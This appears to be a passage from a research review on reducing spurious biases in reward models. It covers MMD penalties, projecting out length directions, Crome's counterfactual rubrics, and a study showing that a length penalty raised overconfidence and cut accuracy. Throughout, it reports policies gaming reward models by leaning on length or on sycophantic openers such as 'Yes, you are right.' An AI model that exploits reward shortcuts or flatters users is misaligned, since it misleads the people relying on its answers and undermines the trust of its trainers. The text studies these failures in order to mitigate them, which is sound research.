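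### Penalising dependence on a known attribute

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds the MMD penalty of Veitch and colleagues to reward-model training, either across all answers or separately among the chosen and rejected ones.

They tested both versions on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In their dataset, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 63% and the separate penalty to 20%.

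This is strong evidence that correcting a reward model can change a policy's behaviour, but the dataset made the task easier. Wang and colleagues added the phrase based on the label, so this part of the data was anticausal, and theory supports using the separate penalty for such data. The result does not show that this penalty would also suit preferences people formed after reading the answers.

Wang and colleagues divided answers to Alpaca prompts into bins by length and penalised differences between the bins. Policies trained with either penalty generally won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They judged these methods by the resulting policies, so their results do not show a gain on a standard reward-model benchmark.

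The penalty can also remove useful information. In an experiment on judging the sentiment of film reviews, the separate penalty reduced the influence of topics such as music and comedy, but the policy's average accuracy on reviews that mentioned these topics fell from 74% to 58%.

### Subtracting length from a finished reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Chaibub Neto's idea in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then averaged the difference between the reward model's last-layer activations for the long and short versions to get a direction for length, and removed each answer's component along that direction before the reward model scored it.

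These pairs avoid much of the problem with causal direction. Fein and colleagues changed length while keeping the question and correctness fixed, so they did not need to infer length's effect from a regression on people's choices. But as with LEACE, projecting out a whole direction may also remove useful information.

The correction had to work in both directions, because an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to prevent this, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. In a further test, Fein and colleagues fitted new directions to 293 prompts and had each of five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to other prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the chosen answers improved on a measure that controls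 for length.

The correction reduced the bias, but average accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested the corrected reward for selecting answers but did not train a policy on it.

The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the five models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. No fixed subtraction works in both cases, because whether agreement is useful depends on whether the user is right.

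*BiasReducer* (2026) also works on an already trained reward model. It uses longer and shorter rewrites to learn how the model represents length, and does the same kind of thing for other named attributes. For each new dataset, it chooses which dependencies to reduce.

### Teaching a reward model what quality is

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do not require the designer to name the shortcuts. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and then produces two kinds of training pairs:

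1. The language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one quality. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
2. The method places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful. The reward model learns to score them equally.

The second kind matters because a more detailed answer is often longer, so the first kind alone could reinforce a preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues applied the method to UltraFeedback. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, a Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 83.5%.

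The Crome experiments also included changes that the reward models had not been trained to ignore, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 types of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to superficial changes remained.

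When each reward model was used to pick the best of 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and an ordinary reward model's in 22%, with the rest tied. This experiment again used the reward only to select answers, not to train a policy.

Crome still depends on a good list of qualities. Joshi and He's analysis suggests that a model trained on edits may rely too little on whatever the edits leave unchanged, including any quality missing from the list. Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem that assumes improving a valued quality does not change a spurious one, though they acknowledge that it can in real answers.

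Other methods search for the shortcuts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores of 50 answer pairs, found six likely biases, and used them to build counterfactual training data. All three reward models tested improved on two bias benchmarks, and their general ability stayed largely the same. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that, under its model of how text arises, the factors behind the intended preferences are identifiable even without a measured stand-in for the spurious ones.

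Benchmarks can contain shortcuts as well. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2 for surface patterns without specifying any in advance, and found length and formatting cues. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals multiplied the odds of one label by 161. A correction that made a reward model ignore such cues could lower its benchmark score even if its judgement improved.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

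Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens to shortcuts that a correction does not target. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a strong reward model, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
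|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The policy wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both problems.

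A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the score is linear in length and confidence, and that both are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers to a prompt. Lowering the weight on length by w changes average confidence by

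−w × Cov(length, confidence) / β.

Expressing doubt takes words, so this covariance may be negative. If it is, confidence rises even though its weight has not changed. The covariance depends on the starting policy, so a benchmark of answers from other sources may not reveal the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting policies that have identical values for every score on a fixed benchmark, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. After training on the corrected reward, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one without improving, and one overcorrects and gets worse.

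The experiment is weaker evidence against subtracting an accurate estimate of the reward model's bias, because it subtracted a fixed penalty instead. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already penalised long answers to mathematics problems, so the extra penalty may have overcorrected. The experiment did not test their more targeted correction.

Estimated corrections can fail too. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relationship between score and length, then subtracts it from the score. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Some questions need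 longer answers than others, so a correction fitted to all prompts together can be wrong when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects. Twelve showed that the policy improved but did not report all the other biases that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies, through answer selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time. Even then, the policy could exploit an unmeasured bias.
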